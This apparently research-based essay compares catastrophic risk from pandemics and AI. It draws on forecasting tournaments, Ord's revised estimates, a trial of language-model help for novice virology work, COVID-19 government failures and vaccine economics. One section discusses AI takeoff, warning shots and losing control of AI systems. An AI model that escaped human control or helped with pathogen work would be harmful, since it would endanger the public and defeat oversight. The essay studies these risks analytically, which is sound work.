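Superforecasters and experts both still put AI above biological risk. Superforecasters thought extinction by AI was 38 times as likely as extinction by an engineered pathogen. Among the experts in each field the ratio was three, as in Ord's table. Those experts were judging their own subjects, which might distort the comparison, but Williams reports that every type of expert in the tournament, including generalists, considered biological risk less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause either a catastrophe or extinction. Asked to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest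 share, Hadshar reports. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity.

### Starting from the historical record

In the main part of the tournament, forecasters discussed a milder disaster, a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. For natural pathogens, they could start from a base rate, or how often such pandemics have happened in the past. Most teams settled on 0.3% to 0.35% a year, but estimates ranged from 0.1% to 0.5%, depending on how far back teams looked and which epidemics they counted. At 0.3% a year, the chance of at least one such pandemic in the 78 years to 2100 is 1 − 0.997^78, or about 21%. Astral Codex Ten, in *The Extinction Tournament*, gives the same base rate as about 25% a century.

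COVID-19 killed about 0.3% of humanity, too few people to count as one of these events, and it barely changed the record the forecasters started from.

Both groups then adjusted the historical rate downward. The superforecasters' final median for a natural pathogen was 3.63% by 2100, or about 0.05% a year, roughly a sixth of the historical rate. The experts' was 8.14%, or about 0.11% a year, roughly a third of it. The main reason was that most of the record comes from centuries without antibiotics, vaccines or disease surveillance, and people are healthier now. One team pointed out that many of the worst epidemics happened when an old disease reached a population that had never been exposed to it, as smallpox did in the Americas. Few such populations are left in a connected world, so a comparable epidemic would require a new disease.

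The teams also listed reasons to think the risk was higher, including faster travel, climate change, denser settlement and ageing populations. They mostly did not say how much weight each consideration deserved, so readers can only infer from the final numbers that the teams gave more weight to the reassuring ones.

COVID-19 probably influenced these forecasts, since at least one team cited faster vaccine development as a reason to expect milder pandemics. That argument is reasonable for slow-spreading diseases, which is how the team limited it. But COVID-19 supports a cut of this size less well than it might seem, because humanity got through it mainly thanks to the virus's low fatality rate. The 1918 flu killed perhaps 5% of humanity only about a century ago.

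We can compare the forecasts with the curves that Cirillo and Taleb, and Corral, fitted to past epidemics. Superforecasters thought a natural pandemic that kills more than 1% of people was 3.6 times as likely as one that kills 10%. On a power law, that ratio corresponds to an exponent α of about 0.56, close to Cirillo and Taleb's 0.6. The experts' ratio was 9.6, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1, so they expected the probability to fall faster as pandemics get larger. Beyond 10%, neither group followed a power law. The superforecasters thought extinction was about 550 times less likely than a pandemic that kills 10% of people, whereas extending their power law to extinction would make it less than four times less likely. The comparison is rough because the two thresholds come from different stages of the tournament, but the forecasters seem to have assumed that something stops natural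 pandemics well short of killing everybody. Humanity's survival for 2,000 centuries suggests the same.

There was little history on which to base estimates of the risk from engineered pathogens. Most teams counted only successful attacks, which gave a base rate of zero for nearly every question about biological weapons. The exception was attacks by states that killed at least 1,000 people, because Japan used such weapons against China during the Second World War. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts computer security, where experts can consult decades of recorded breaches, with biological risk, where they have to reason about sophisticated attacks that have never happened.

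The teams mostly expected technology to let more people make a dangerous pathogen. They disagreed about how hard it would be to make one lethal enough, and many doubted that anybody would choose such an indiscriminate weapon when easier ones exist. By the end, the median estimate of the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100 was 4% among superforecasters and 10.25% among experts. Both are slightly higher than the same group's estimate for natural pathogens, even though the several past pandemics that deadly were all natural.

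### What Ord thinks COVID-19 changed

Ord comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. He finished the text of *The Precipice* before the outbreak and returned to its estimates in a lecture on 4 February 2024 at an effective altruism conference in California. In the published version, *The Precipice Revisited*, he says that COVID-19 was not an existential risk but had implications for such risks.

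Some of these were bad. He had written in the book that people would unite against a clear and present danger. They did at first, but within months they split along the usual political and national lines, and he concluded that defenders have to use those early months well. He had also held the WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in very high regard, and he thought neither lived up to it. One explanation he had heard was that such bodies once had the skills to manage a crisis but lost them over decades without needing them.

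Ord called the pandemic a warning shot because it let everybody imagine a disaster that upends daily life around the world for years, which hardly anybody could do in 2019. But the reaction was smaller than he expected. People in biosecurity had prepared for a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments overspend for a while and then forget. He thought Britain and the United States never went through the panic phase, and that their spending on defence against future pandemics was disappointing from the start.

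The good news was how quickly COVID-19 vaccines were developed. New vaccines had usually taken many years, and the expert consensus was that this one would take at least a couple, but several were ready within a year. Ord thinks faster vaccines would help in worse pandemics too, because every other measure only helps people hold out until a vaccine arrives, and a shorter wait is easier to survive.

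He was most surprised by how little people cared where the virus came from. He thought it very plausible that the virus escaped from a laboratory doing well-meant but risky research, and he thought credible investigations were about evenly split on the question. Yet gain-of-function research was continuing much as before.

Not all of Ord's changes came from COVID-19. He was excited about sequencing all the genetic material in a sample from a patient or waste water, which can reveal a previously unknown disease. He also hoped for better ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light in shared buildings. Both would work against natural and engineered germs, require little from the public and be of little use to an attacker. But biotechnology had been getting easier for less skilled people for years, and Ord thought that language models would speed this up and raise the risk of bioterrorism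 unless developers removed the dangerous abilities. He did not think they changed the nature of the risk.

In the lecture, Ord restated his estimates of 1 in 30 for pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI. He said that he rounds his figures, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had moved that far. He described climate risk as down, nuclear risk as up, and pandemics and AI as both "mixed". With such coarse rounding, a risk that had doubled might look unchanged. Still, the largest pandemic in a century, with a plausible laboratory origin, was not enough to make him revise his pandemic estimate in either direction.

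In the lecture, Ord also distinguishes between changing a risk and discovering that it was always higher or lower than we thought. The poor performance of governments was mostly a discovery, because their weaknesses already existed in 2019, when Ord was finishing his estimate, but he didn't know how bad they were. By contrast, the vaccine platforms now exist and have been used in one emergency, so they make the next pandemic less dangerous than it would have been.

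### The later increase came from AI

By 2025 forecasters were giving higher estimates, but only if AI systems gained certain abilities. Williams and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 strong generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a language model could match the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. If the annual risk stayed constant, the chance over a decade would be about 3% at the lower estimate and 14% at the higher one.

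There is no comparable estimate from before COVID-19 for the 0.3%. The nearest earlier figure is from 2022, when superforecasters expected 0.19 attacks of this size by 2050, or about 0.7% a year. They were a different group, and their figure covers later and perhaps more dangerous years, but it gives no reason to think that the baseline was rising before the question included AI.

The baseline may even be low, depending on how one counts COVID-19. Parry and colleagues used nearly the same question but included accidental releases as well as deliberate ones. Someone who thinks, like Ord, that the evidence on the pandemic's origin is about evenly balanced would count it as half an event in the past century, or 0.5% a year before adding any risk of attack.

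Most of those surveyed expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but it already had. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, matched the top team in tests the Forecasting Research Institute ran with the non-profit SecureBio. The experts put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live flu virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their models closed and hard to trick into giving dangerous help, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

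Taken literally, the result means the experts should have raised their estimate to 1.5% as soon as they heard about o3. But they presumably cared about the test because they took a high score as a sign that AI could help people do real laboratory work, and the best evidence on whether it can is less alarming.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques. Everyone could search the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people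 with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance.

The models helped with parts of the work. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 69% of them completed the task of growing human cells, compared with 55% of those without AI, a gap just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. But the models often got technical details wrong, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people with AI became less confident in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

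The trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and with so few successes they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make the task harder in real life. They also warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, because later models, better tools and users who know how to question the models could all lead to larger gains. The models in the trial are now more than a year old. The trial does show that a model can match expert virologists on a written test yet give beginners little help, at least on the outcome that mattered most.

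Parry and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the result, and most of them expected AI to help far more than it did. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, at 30% and 40%, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the result. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 people lowering their estimate, 30 keeping it the same and nine raising it.

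That is a small change, and the estimates already varied widely. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Knowing the result and one another's forecasts narrowed it considerably. The forecasters said their median would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, and to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. They did not expect this soon, predicting a success rate with AI of 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one.

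However, forecasters have a poor record of predicting how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. So forecasters have tended to underestimate how well AI would do on tests and overestimate how much that would help a beginner in the laboratory. These errors push estimates of biological risk in opposite directions, and nobody knows which will matter more for the next generation of models.

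The same comparison doesn't show whether 0.01% or 1% was the better estimate of the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the short-run questions overall, and people's accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with how high their estimates of the long-run risks were.

All the figures from 2025 on are for epidemics with at least 100,000 deaths or, in one survey, $1 trillion in damage. COVID-19 killed more than 200 times as many people as that death threshold, and Lewis's threshold of 10% of humanity is 8,000 times higher. AI help for beginners might make small attacks five times as likely but hardly change the chance of the worst ones, which could depend on a few highly skilled people. If AI eventually helps those people most, it could instead raise the chance of the worst attacks more than that of small ones.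 Neither survey asked whether AI would affect the chances of small and large attacks differently.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the newest panel in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. It asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, but did not ask separately about pandemics. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe of this size by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was 15% with rapid progress. The median expert attributed about 30% of the total risk to AI in the slow case and about two-thirds in the rapid case.

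The panel disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a disaster without it was hard to imagine. Others thought the risks that didn't involve AI were still substantial. On the first view, a pandemic that someone starts with AI's help would count towards AI risk, and part of the reason forecasters rate AI risk higher than pandemic risk would be how they label the same event.

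## What did the response of governments and health agencies show about handling a fast-moving catastrophe?

Forecasts of catastrophic pandemics rest partly on a guess about how well governments would respond. During COVID-19, several of the world's richest and best-equipped governments lost weeks that they could have used. The reasons ranged from a botched laboratory procedure to a hesitant cabinet, and they call for different remedies. Only some of these failures would be likely to recur with a threat like AI.

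### The faulty American test kits

The full genome of the virus became public on 12 January 2020. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began designing a test at once and started sending kits to state laboratories on 5 February, according to CLP's *Early COVID-19 Tests Scrutinized in CDC Internal Investigation*. That was fast, but the kits, which looked for stretches of the virus's genetic material labelled N1, N2 and N3, didn't work properly. They could give a positive result for the negative control, a sample that contains no virus, and a laboratory that saw this couldn't trust its other positive results.

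CDC researchers later concluded that synthetic genetic material had contaminated the N1 component of the agency's first COVID-19 test and that the N3 component had an unnoticed design flaw, according to BuzzFeed News' *The CDC Blames Contamination And Design Flaws*. A June 2020 government summary had blamed contamination in one CDC laboratory, not the design.

According to an internal review that NPR obtained, CDC officials released the test kit even though a final quality check suggested that it could fail 33% of the time. Half a dozen laboratory officials told NPR that such a result would normally stop a test from being released. In *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), the health department's inspector general interviewed the kits' developers and blamed weak internal controls.

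On 26 February, the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical tests, allowed laboratories to use the kits without the N3 component. By 3 March, 46 public health laboratories could run the test. Although part of the fix was to leave out a component, it still took three weeks. During that time officials had little idea where the virus was spreading, and the delay hurt the early response, particularly in New York City.

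The CDC had the skill to design a test and eventually made a good one, but it lacked a rule that somebody would enforce under pressure. That is much easier to fix than a lack of scientists.

### Masks and airborne spread

Health agencies at first thought that the virus spread mostly through contaminated surfaces and droplets that fall to the ground within a couple of metres. If so, keeping apart and washing hands should stop most infections. But if infected people also breathe out tiny particles that stay in the air, it can be dangerous to be anywhere in a stuffy room, and people need ventilation and good masks.

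Epidemiologists had underestimated airborne spread, which Ord considers one of the big lessons of the pandemic. He was surprised by how rarely people caught COVID-19 on planes, even when they sat near an infected passenger, and he attributes much of this to the planes' air filters.

The British government's slogans show how slowly official advice changed. Hallett's (2025) report for the UK's public inquiry reproduces posters that include "Stay Home, Protect the NHS, Save Lives" from April 2020. By September the slogan was "Hands, Face, Space", and by March 2021, a year after the first lockdown, the government had added "Fresh Air".

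Many Western officials also discouraged the public from wearing masks at first, partly to save a scarce supply for hospital staff, and then recommended them within months. The shortage was itself a failure of preparation, because these governments had weeks to buy more. The early advice also confused the sound claim that nurses needed masks more than the public did with the unsound claim that masks did little for the public.

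Scientists may have been right to want strong evidence before declaring the virus airborne, but a government can recommend opening windows while the evidence is still uncertain, because it takes little effort. A lockdown needs a much stronger justification.

### Late restrictions in Britain

The most thorough account of late decisions comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which took evidence from the ministers and advisers who made them. Its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, published in November 2025, describes the responses of the UK, Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments as repeatedly "too little, too late".

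British ministers had plenty of scientific advice. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) first met on 22 January 2020, two months before the lockdown. By February 2022 it had met 105 times, and more than 350 scientists had contributed. But the country could test few people and had poor surveillance, so nobody could tell how far the virus had spread. The health department gave misleading assurances, and officials widely believed the country was well prepared.

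The British government's first aim was to slow the virus. By 13 March 2020 it was clear that there were several times more cases than officials had estimated, and that this approach risked overwhelming hospitals. Ministers advised people to distance themselves on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. Italy had locked down on 9 March, Ireland on the 12th, Spain on the 14th and Austria on the 16th, according to *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*.

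Heather Hallett, who chaired the UK's COVID-19 inquiry, concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. She reported that this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48%.

The figure of 23,000 is less solid than it first appeared. Ed Humpherson, head of Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation, objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, a letter of 19 February 2026, that the inquiry's executive summary had treated a model's output as an established fact. He had also checked the model's assumptions with Neil Ferguson, the epidemiologist who gave the evidence, and found that it moved the voluntary measures a week earlier as well as the lockdown. Bringing forward only the compulsory lockdown would presumably have saved fewer people. Ben Connah, the inquiry's secretary, accepted in *Ben Connah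 to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive, but said that Hallett had based her finding on all the evidence and that the model only illustrated it.

Humpherson did not dispute the conclusion about timing, and it would be hard to, because when infections are growing exponentially, a measure introduced a week earlier begins when the outbreak is much smaller. The inquiry also found that the compulsory lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the advisory restrictions had come sooner, so people who dislike lockdowns have as much reason to want early action as people who support them.

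The four UK governments were slow to learn this lesson. England lifted most restrictions on 4 July 2020 despite advice that this was high-risk, and none of the four governments planned much for a second wave. A short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented the English lockdown of 5 November. Welsh ministers were advised on 5 October to tighten restrictions but waited until 23 October to do so. In Northern Ireland, advisers asked for six weeks of restrictions, and badly divided politicians agreed to four. When the more contagious Alpha variant arrived, all four governments waited until infections were critical before acting.

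By the time Delta emerged in March 2021, governments had learned to act in good time, and they postponed their plans to reopen so that more people could get vaccinated. Before that, they had responded late three times in a year, even though the threat behaved much the same way each time.

### What worked

Much of the response worked. Hallett rejects the view that the lockdowns were a mistake, because she found that once the government had let infections rise so far, the alternative was an unacceptable loss of life. The "Stay At Home" campaign persuaded most people to comply, although it also discouraged some who needed medical treatment from leaving home. In the autumn of 2020, Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures. Cases there grew more gradually, and it avoided a nationwide lockdown. In December 2020, Britain became the first country to approve a vaccine.

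Some of the success was due to luck. The Omicron variant was less severe than earlier variants, but it spread so widely that more than 30,000 people in the UK died with COVID-19 between November 2021 and June 2022. The inquiry found that the governments had taken a risk in the second half of 2021, and that the consequences would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as they had been or the vaccines less effective.

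### Did preparedness predict results?

Britain was confident in its own readiness, and the United States also appeared well prepared. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their capacity to deal with epidemics, ranked the United States first. A few months later, the country's main public health agency shipped a COVID-19 test that didn't work.

A 2022 study in the *Lancet* compared many countries and found that those where people trusted their government and one another tended to have fewer infections, while high preparedness scores made no clear difference. Trust plausibly helped because most measures against COVID-19 depended on people choosing to follow them. But high-trust countries also tend to have other advantages, such as honest government, which may explain some of the difference, and trust is hard to build during an emergency.

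Comparing countries' preparedness scores with their reported COVID-19 deaths can easily mislead. Rich countries score well partly because they have good laboratories and hospitals, which also help them count more of their dead. Their people tend to be older too, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to older people. A simple table of reported deaths will therefore make well-prepared countries look worse than they were. Later work that compares excess deaths and adjusts for age has found that better-scoring countries tended to lose fewer people than their age structure would suggest.

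Preparedness probably helped on average, but it didn't guarantee that a government would use what it had. An index can record whether a country has a capable laboratory or a committee of experts much more easily than it can score whether officials will hold back a faulty test kit or a prime minister will act on advice he dislikes.

### Would a warning shot lead to preparation for AI?

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, drew lessons for AI from these failures in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). A "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from being useful to transforming the world. Krakovna used AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's definition, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year.

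Many people expect a slow AI takeoff to be safer than a fast one because society would have time to learn from weaker systems, respond to warning signs and agree that there is a problem. Krakovna argued that COVID-19 offered the same opportunities and that most institutions wasted them.

Governments had experience with earlier epidemics such as SARS but did not adapt the lessons to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the epidemic spread in China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu". They seemed prudent, while people who wanted early action seemed to be panicking. Krakovna expected the same with AI, where sceptics can respond to each new advance by saying that it isn't real AI.

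She concluded that, unless institutions improve, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one. Governments had failed to take cheap precautions against pandemics, a familiar danger with obvious consequences, which is a bad sign for how they would handle a danger that is harder to picture.

One reader objected that most institutions acted within about two months, between mid-January and mid-March, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough if the important decisions about AI take place over years. He conceded that AI might never produce a crisis that forces governments to decide quickly. He also thought that the aim in AI is to prevent faults in powerful systems by finding them in weak ones, whereas nobody can hope to prevent every pandemic. Krakovna replied that governments can prevent some pandemics by reducing contact with wild animals and improving laboratory safety.

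Another reader thought the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff because the virus appeared suddenly. In a slow takeoff, the reader argued, AI would already be doing much of the world's work before it became dangerous. Others answered that swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had been warnings. Krakovna partly accepted the objection. She thought the response in 2020 was a better analogy for a takeoff lasting months, while the lack of preparation before 2020 was a better analogy for a slow takeoff. She was not very confident in the comparison overall, and said COVID-19 had only slightly changed her view of AI risk.

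A review posted under her essay after Omicron appeared noted that people had taken a long time to agree on masks and airborne spread, and that many buildings were still putting effort into disinfecting surfaces. But it also noted that governments had generally reacted to Omicron faster than to the original virus, which suggests that institutions get better with practice, at least on warnings that resemble earlier ones. Britain's handling of Delta also suggests this. If the same holds for AI, a few small disasters could help governments handle later ones, provided that the later ones resemble them and leave time for a second attempt.

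Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was more pessimistic in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). In early 2021 he had advised effective altruists to do everything they could to improve government policy on biological risk, as practice for AI. His test was whether governments would adopt a global ban on gain-of-function research, or a better policy of similar ambition. A pandemic had just killed millions of people, and he thought only a handful of researchers had a strong interest in continuing that work, much of it publicly funded. By October 2022 he thought the effort had achieved "approximately nothing". He saw little reason to expect governments to do better on AI, where enormous commercial interests favour pressing ahead and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

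Other LessWrong users who replied to Soares (2022) mostly accepted that governments had done badly, but disagreed about how much to conclude from that. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, observed that governments can be competent at one thing and incompetent at something easier, and that COVID-19 is only one example. He still put the chance of a sane response to AI at perhaps 10%.

Readers suggested some successes, including the slow spread of nuclear weapons, the taboo on chemical weapons and the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. One reader recalled a finding by Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. People do want advanced AI. Nuclear weapons are the best counterexample, since many states had reason to want them, but the two superpowers both wanted to stop their spread and could pressure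 their allies. A warning shot from AI might give the United States and China a similar shared interest, but it would not give them the same power over everyone else unless AI stayed as hard to acquire as nuclear weapons.

Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, who both work on AI safety, disagreed with Soares about where a warning shot would have its effect. They expected it to matter mainly by changing what AI companies do, whether or not governments acted. Responding to a pandemic requires millions of people to change their behaviour, whereas a few AI companies could make a large difference by changing theirs, although each would worry about falling behind the others.

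Eli Lifland, a forecaster, estimated the probability of each step by which a warning shot could reduce AI risk. He gave a 75% chance that at least one warning shot occurs, 50% that people worried about AI have a good plan ready, 35% that they have the influence to carry it out, and 5% that the plan then turns a disaster into a good future. The product is about 0.66%, which he considered fairly high for a single way of reducing AI risk. All four numbers are guesses. The last is by far the lowest because he thinks AI risk is hard to reduce at all, so even a perfect government response to the warning would not raise the total very much.

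Governments had advantages in 2020 that they would lack with AI. They knew what a pandemic was and had agencies to deal with one. Deaths in Wuhan and then in northern Italy showed them what was coming. An early loss of control over an AI system might kill nobody, and experts might disagree about whether it was a warning. In these respects Krakovna's argument is stronger than the analogy alone suggests, because governments failed at what should have been the easier task.

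The comparison is weaker on speed. Many of the worst failures of 2020 were delays of days or weeks while infections were multiplying, but a government that takes two months to decide could cope well with a problem that develops over five years. Whether AI will allow that much time is one of the main disagreements in the field, and COVID-19 offers no evidence on it.

### Do weak institutions favour biosecurity or AI?

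Poor government increases both pandemic risk and AI risk, and Ord's estimates give a rough idea of how much. Someone who accepted his figures and then lost all faith in humanity's response would double their estimate of the total risk. COVID-19 justifies a smaller increase, well within Ord's margin of error, because governments did respond, late and clumsily, and they improved.

It is less clear how to divide this increase between pandemic risk and AI risk. The evidence bears more directly on pandemics, since many of the same agencies would handle the next one. But governments may matter more for AI, where safety could require rival countries and companies to hold back from something profitable. Neither consideration is obviously stronger, so the fairest reading is that weak institutions make both problems more important by a similar amount.

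The government failures of 2020 affect which projects are worth funding. Plans that depend on a minister taking an unpopular decision within days now look worse, and defences that don't need such a decision look better. Biosecurity has many of these defences, including cleaner indoor air and waste-water sequencing, which Ord is hopeful about. Governments might still have to pay for them or require them in buildings, but could do so gradually, before a pandemic starts. The nearest equivalents in AI are technical research on making systems safe and agreements with the few companies at the frontier. Nobody has yet shown that the research will succeed, and the companies profit from going faster, so the failures of 2020 give biosecurity a modest advantage on tractability.

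## Does the speed of the COVID-19 vaccines show that pandemic defence is tractable?

Vaccines were the part of the COVID-19 response that went much better than experts expected. Biosecurity already compared well with AI on tractability, and it looks more tractable still if money can buy protection against a new disease within a year.

### From genome to first dose

The virus's genome became public on 12 January 2020. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a partnership of governments and philanthropies that pays for vaccine development, was among the first to fund COVID-19 vaccines that month, according to Business Standard's *Anti-vaccine sentiment threatens pandemic preparedness* (2026). Britain approved a vaccine in December, and on the 8th, 331 days after the genome became public, the first person received a dose outside a clinical trial.

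*Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026) reports that vaccines usually take a decade or more to reach that point. Development had been much slower in earlier emergencies. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, researchers needed more than 160 days just to give the first volunteer an experimental vaccine, even though early work on it had begun before the epidemic.

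Vaccine development was fast in 2020 partly because researchers had already done some of the work. Studies of related coronaviruses had shown which part of the virus a vaccine should teach the immune system to recognise. Researchers had also spent years on mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells instructions for making a harmless piece of the virus, so once the delivery method works, researchers can adapt it to a new virus by changing the instructions. They call a reusable method like this a platform.

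Developers saved the rest of the time by running in parallel the steps that companies normally take in order. A vaccine usually goes through a small trial for safety, a larger one for dose and immune response, and then one with thousands of people to see whether it prevents disease. Companies wait for good results before paying for the next stage, and they build up production last because most candidates fail. In 2020, trial stages overlapped, and manufacturers made doses before anybody knew whether the vaccines worked. Governments made this possible by accepting much of the financial risk. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, paid for trials and production at the same time, and other governments signed contracts to buy doses that might have proved useless.

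Benjamin and colleagues added up what the world spent on COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 and 2021:

| What the money paid for | Cost, 2021 dollars |
|---|---|
| Advance purchase agreements | $42.7 billion |
| Companies' own investment in development and manufacturing | $14.1 billion |
| Public and non-profit funding for development | $13.2 billion |
| Delivering the first year's doses | $8.9 billion |
| Other manufacturing | $0.4 billion |
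| Total | $79.4 billion |

More than half of the money went on promises to buy vaccines. The total leaves out the basic research done before the pandemic, because economists treat money already spent as irrelevant to a new decision. That is reasonable for judging the spending of 2020, but it understates the cost of matching that speed again, since an equally fast vaccine against an unfamiliar kind of virus would require paying for the basic research too.

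### Where time was still lost

Researchers had candidate vaccines within weeks and spent most of the year testing whether they worked. Money can speed up that testing only up to a point, because an effectiveness trial compares how many vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers fall ill, and it can't finish until enough of them have. The COVID-19 trials finished quickly partly because the virus was spreading so fast.

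Production and distribution took longer still. A year after the first dose, 55.9% of the world's people had received at least one (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022, *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*). But 69% of people in rich countries had completed their initial vaccination, compared with under 4% in low-income countries. COVAX, the international dose-sharing scheme, aimed to vaccinate 20% of people in poorer countries by the end of 2021 and missed that target in many of them. Rich countries had bought a disproportionate share of the supply, manufacturers did not deliver what they owed COVAX, and some doses arrived shortly before they expired. Many people also declined to be vaccinated.

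The WHO had a higher target of vaccinating 40% of people in every country. According to CIDRAP's *COVID-19 vaccines saved an estimated 20 million lives in 1 year*, meeting it would have saved about 600,000 more lives and more than doubled the number saved in low-income countries. Effective vaccines had already been developed when these people died.

### How many lives did the vaccines save?

Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, or 19.8 million if COVID-19's toll is measured by excess deaths. In *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination during 2020-2024* (2025), Ioannidis and three colleagues estimated about 2.5 million over nearly four years, roughly an eighth of Watson's larger figure.

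Watson and colleagues modelled the epidemic in each of 185 countries and territories, excluding China. They fitted each model to the deaths that had occurred to estimate how readily the virus was spreading at each point, apart from the effects of immunity. They then reran the models with the same estimates of spread but no vaccines. The simulations without vaccines had 31.4 million deaths in the year, 19.8 million more than those with them.

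The second run assumes that people would have behaved the same way without vaccines. But governments reopened in 2021 because many older people were protected. Without vaccines, governments would presumably have kept more restrictions, and frightened people would have stayed at home. Watson and colleagues say they did not adjust for this because nobody can predict how governments would have responded. The assumption raises their estimate, but it also means the model leaves out the benefit of people returning to normal life.

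A rough check suggests that 19.8 million is too high. About 6.4 million people in the modelled countries had died before vaccination began. Adding the 31.4 million gives 37.8 million deaths, or 0.6% of those countries' population. The median country's infection fatality rate before vaccines was between 0.3% and 0.5%, so at that rate even infecting everybody once would not cause that many deaths. Delta was deadlier than the original virus, and overwhelmed hospitals would have raised the rate further, so the figure isn't impossible, but it would require nearly everything to have gone wrong at once.

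Ioannidis and colleagues object that earlier studies concentrated on the period before Omicron and relied on strong modelling assumptions without accounting for all the uncertainty. Their estimate ranges from 1.4 to 4.0 million deaths prevented, and is equivalent to one for every 5,400 doses, according to HealthDay (2025). Watson's larger figure implies one for every 280 doses. The later study includes several billion more doses, many given to people who already had some immunity, which accounts for a factor of about two and a half in the gap. The remaining factor of eight comes from the two teams' different assumptions about what would have happened without vaccines.

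The lower estimate looks too low. People aged 60 and over account for 90% of the lives in it, or about 2.25 million, according to EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination*. If infection would have killed 2% of unvaccinated people in that age group, and vaccines prevented four in five of those deaths, then 2.25 million lives saved corresponds to about 140 million infections among roughly a billion people. That seems low for a virus that eventually reached almost everyone, although Omicron was milder and many older people had caught COVID-19 before their first dose. A third study, *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign*, found that vaccines had prevented more than 1.5 million deaths in just 12 countries by November 2021, using only reported deaths. It would be surprising if the other countries and the next three years together added only a million.

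The true number of lives saved is probably between the two estimates, which are far apart, but where it falls hardly affects whether the spending was worthwhile. The $79.4 billion comes to about $4,000 a life if the vaccines saved 19.8 million people, and about $32,000, or somewhat more with the cost of later doses, if they saved 2.5 million. Governments in rich countries routinely pay more than that to save a life.

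Benjamin and colleagues put the return at between $60 and $809 for each dollar, depending mainly on how they valued a life. Those figures are based on Watson's larger estimate. If the benefits were an eighth as large, the lowest return would still be about $7. The savings on hospital care and lost work would fall from $786 billion to about $100 billion, which would still cover the cost.

The number of lives saved per dose was low partly because COVID-19 seldom killed the young, and most doses went to people who would have survived without them. A vaccine against a disease that killed one in eight infected people at every age would save far more lives per dose.

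### Why speed is not enough on its own

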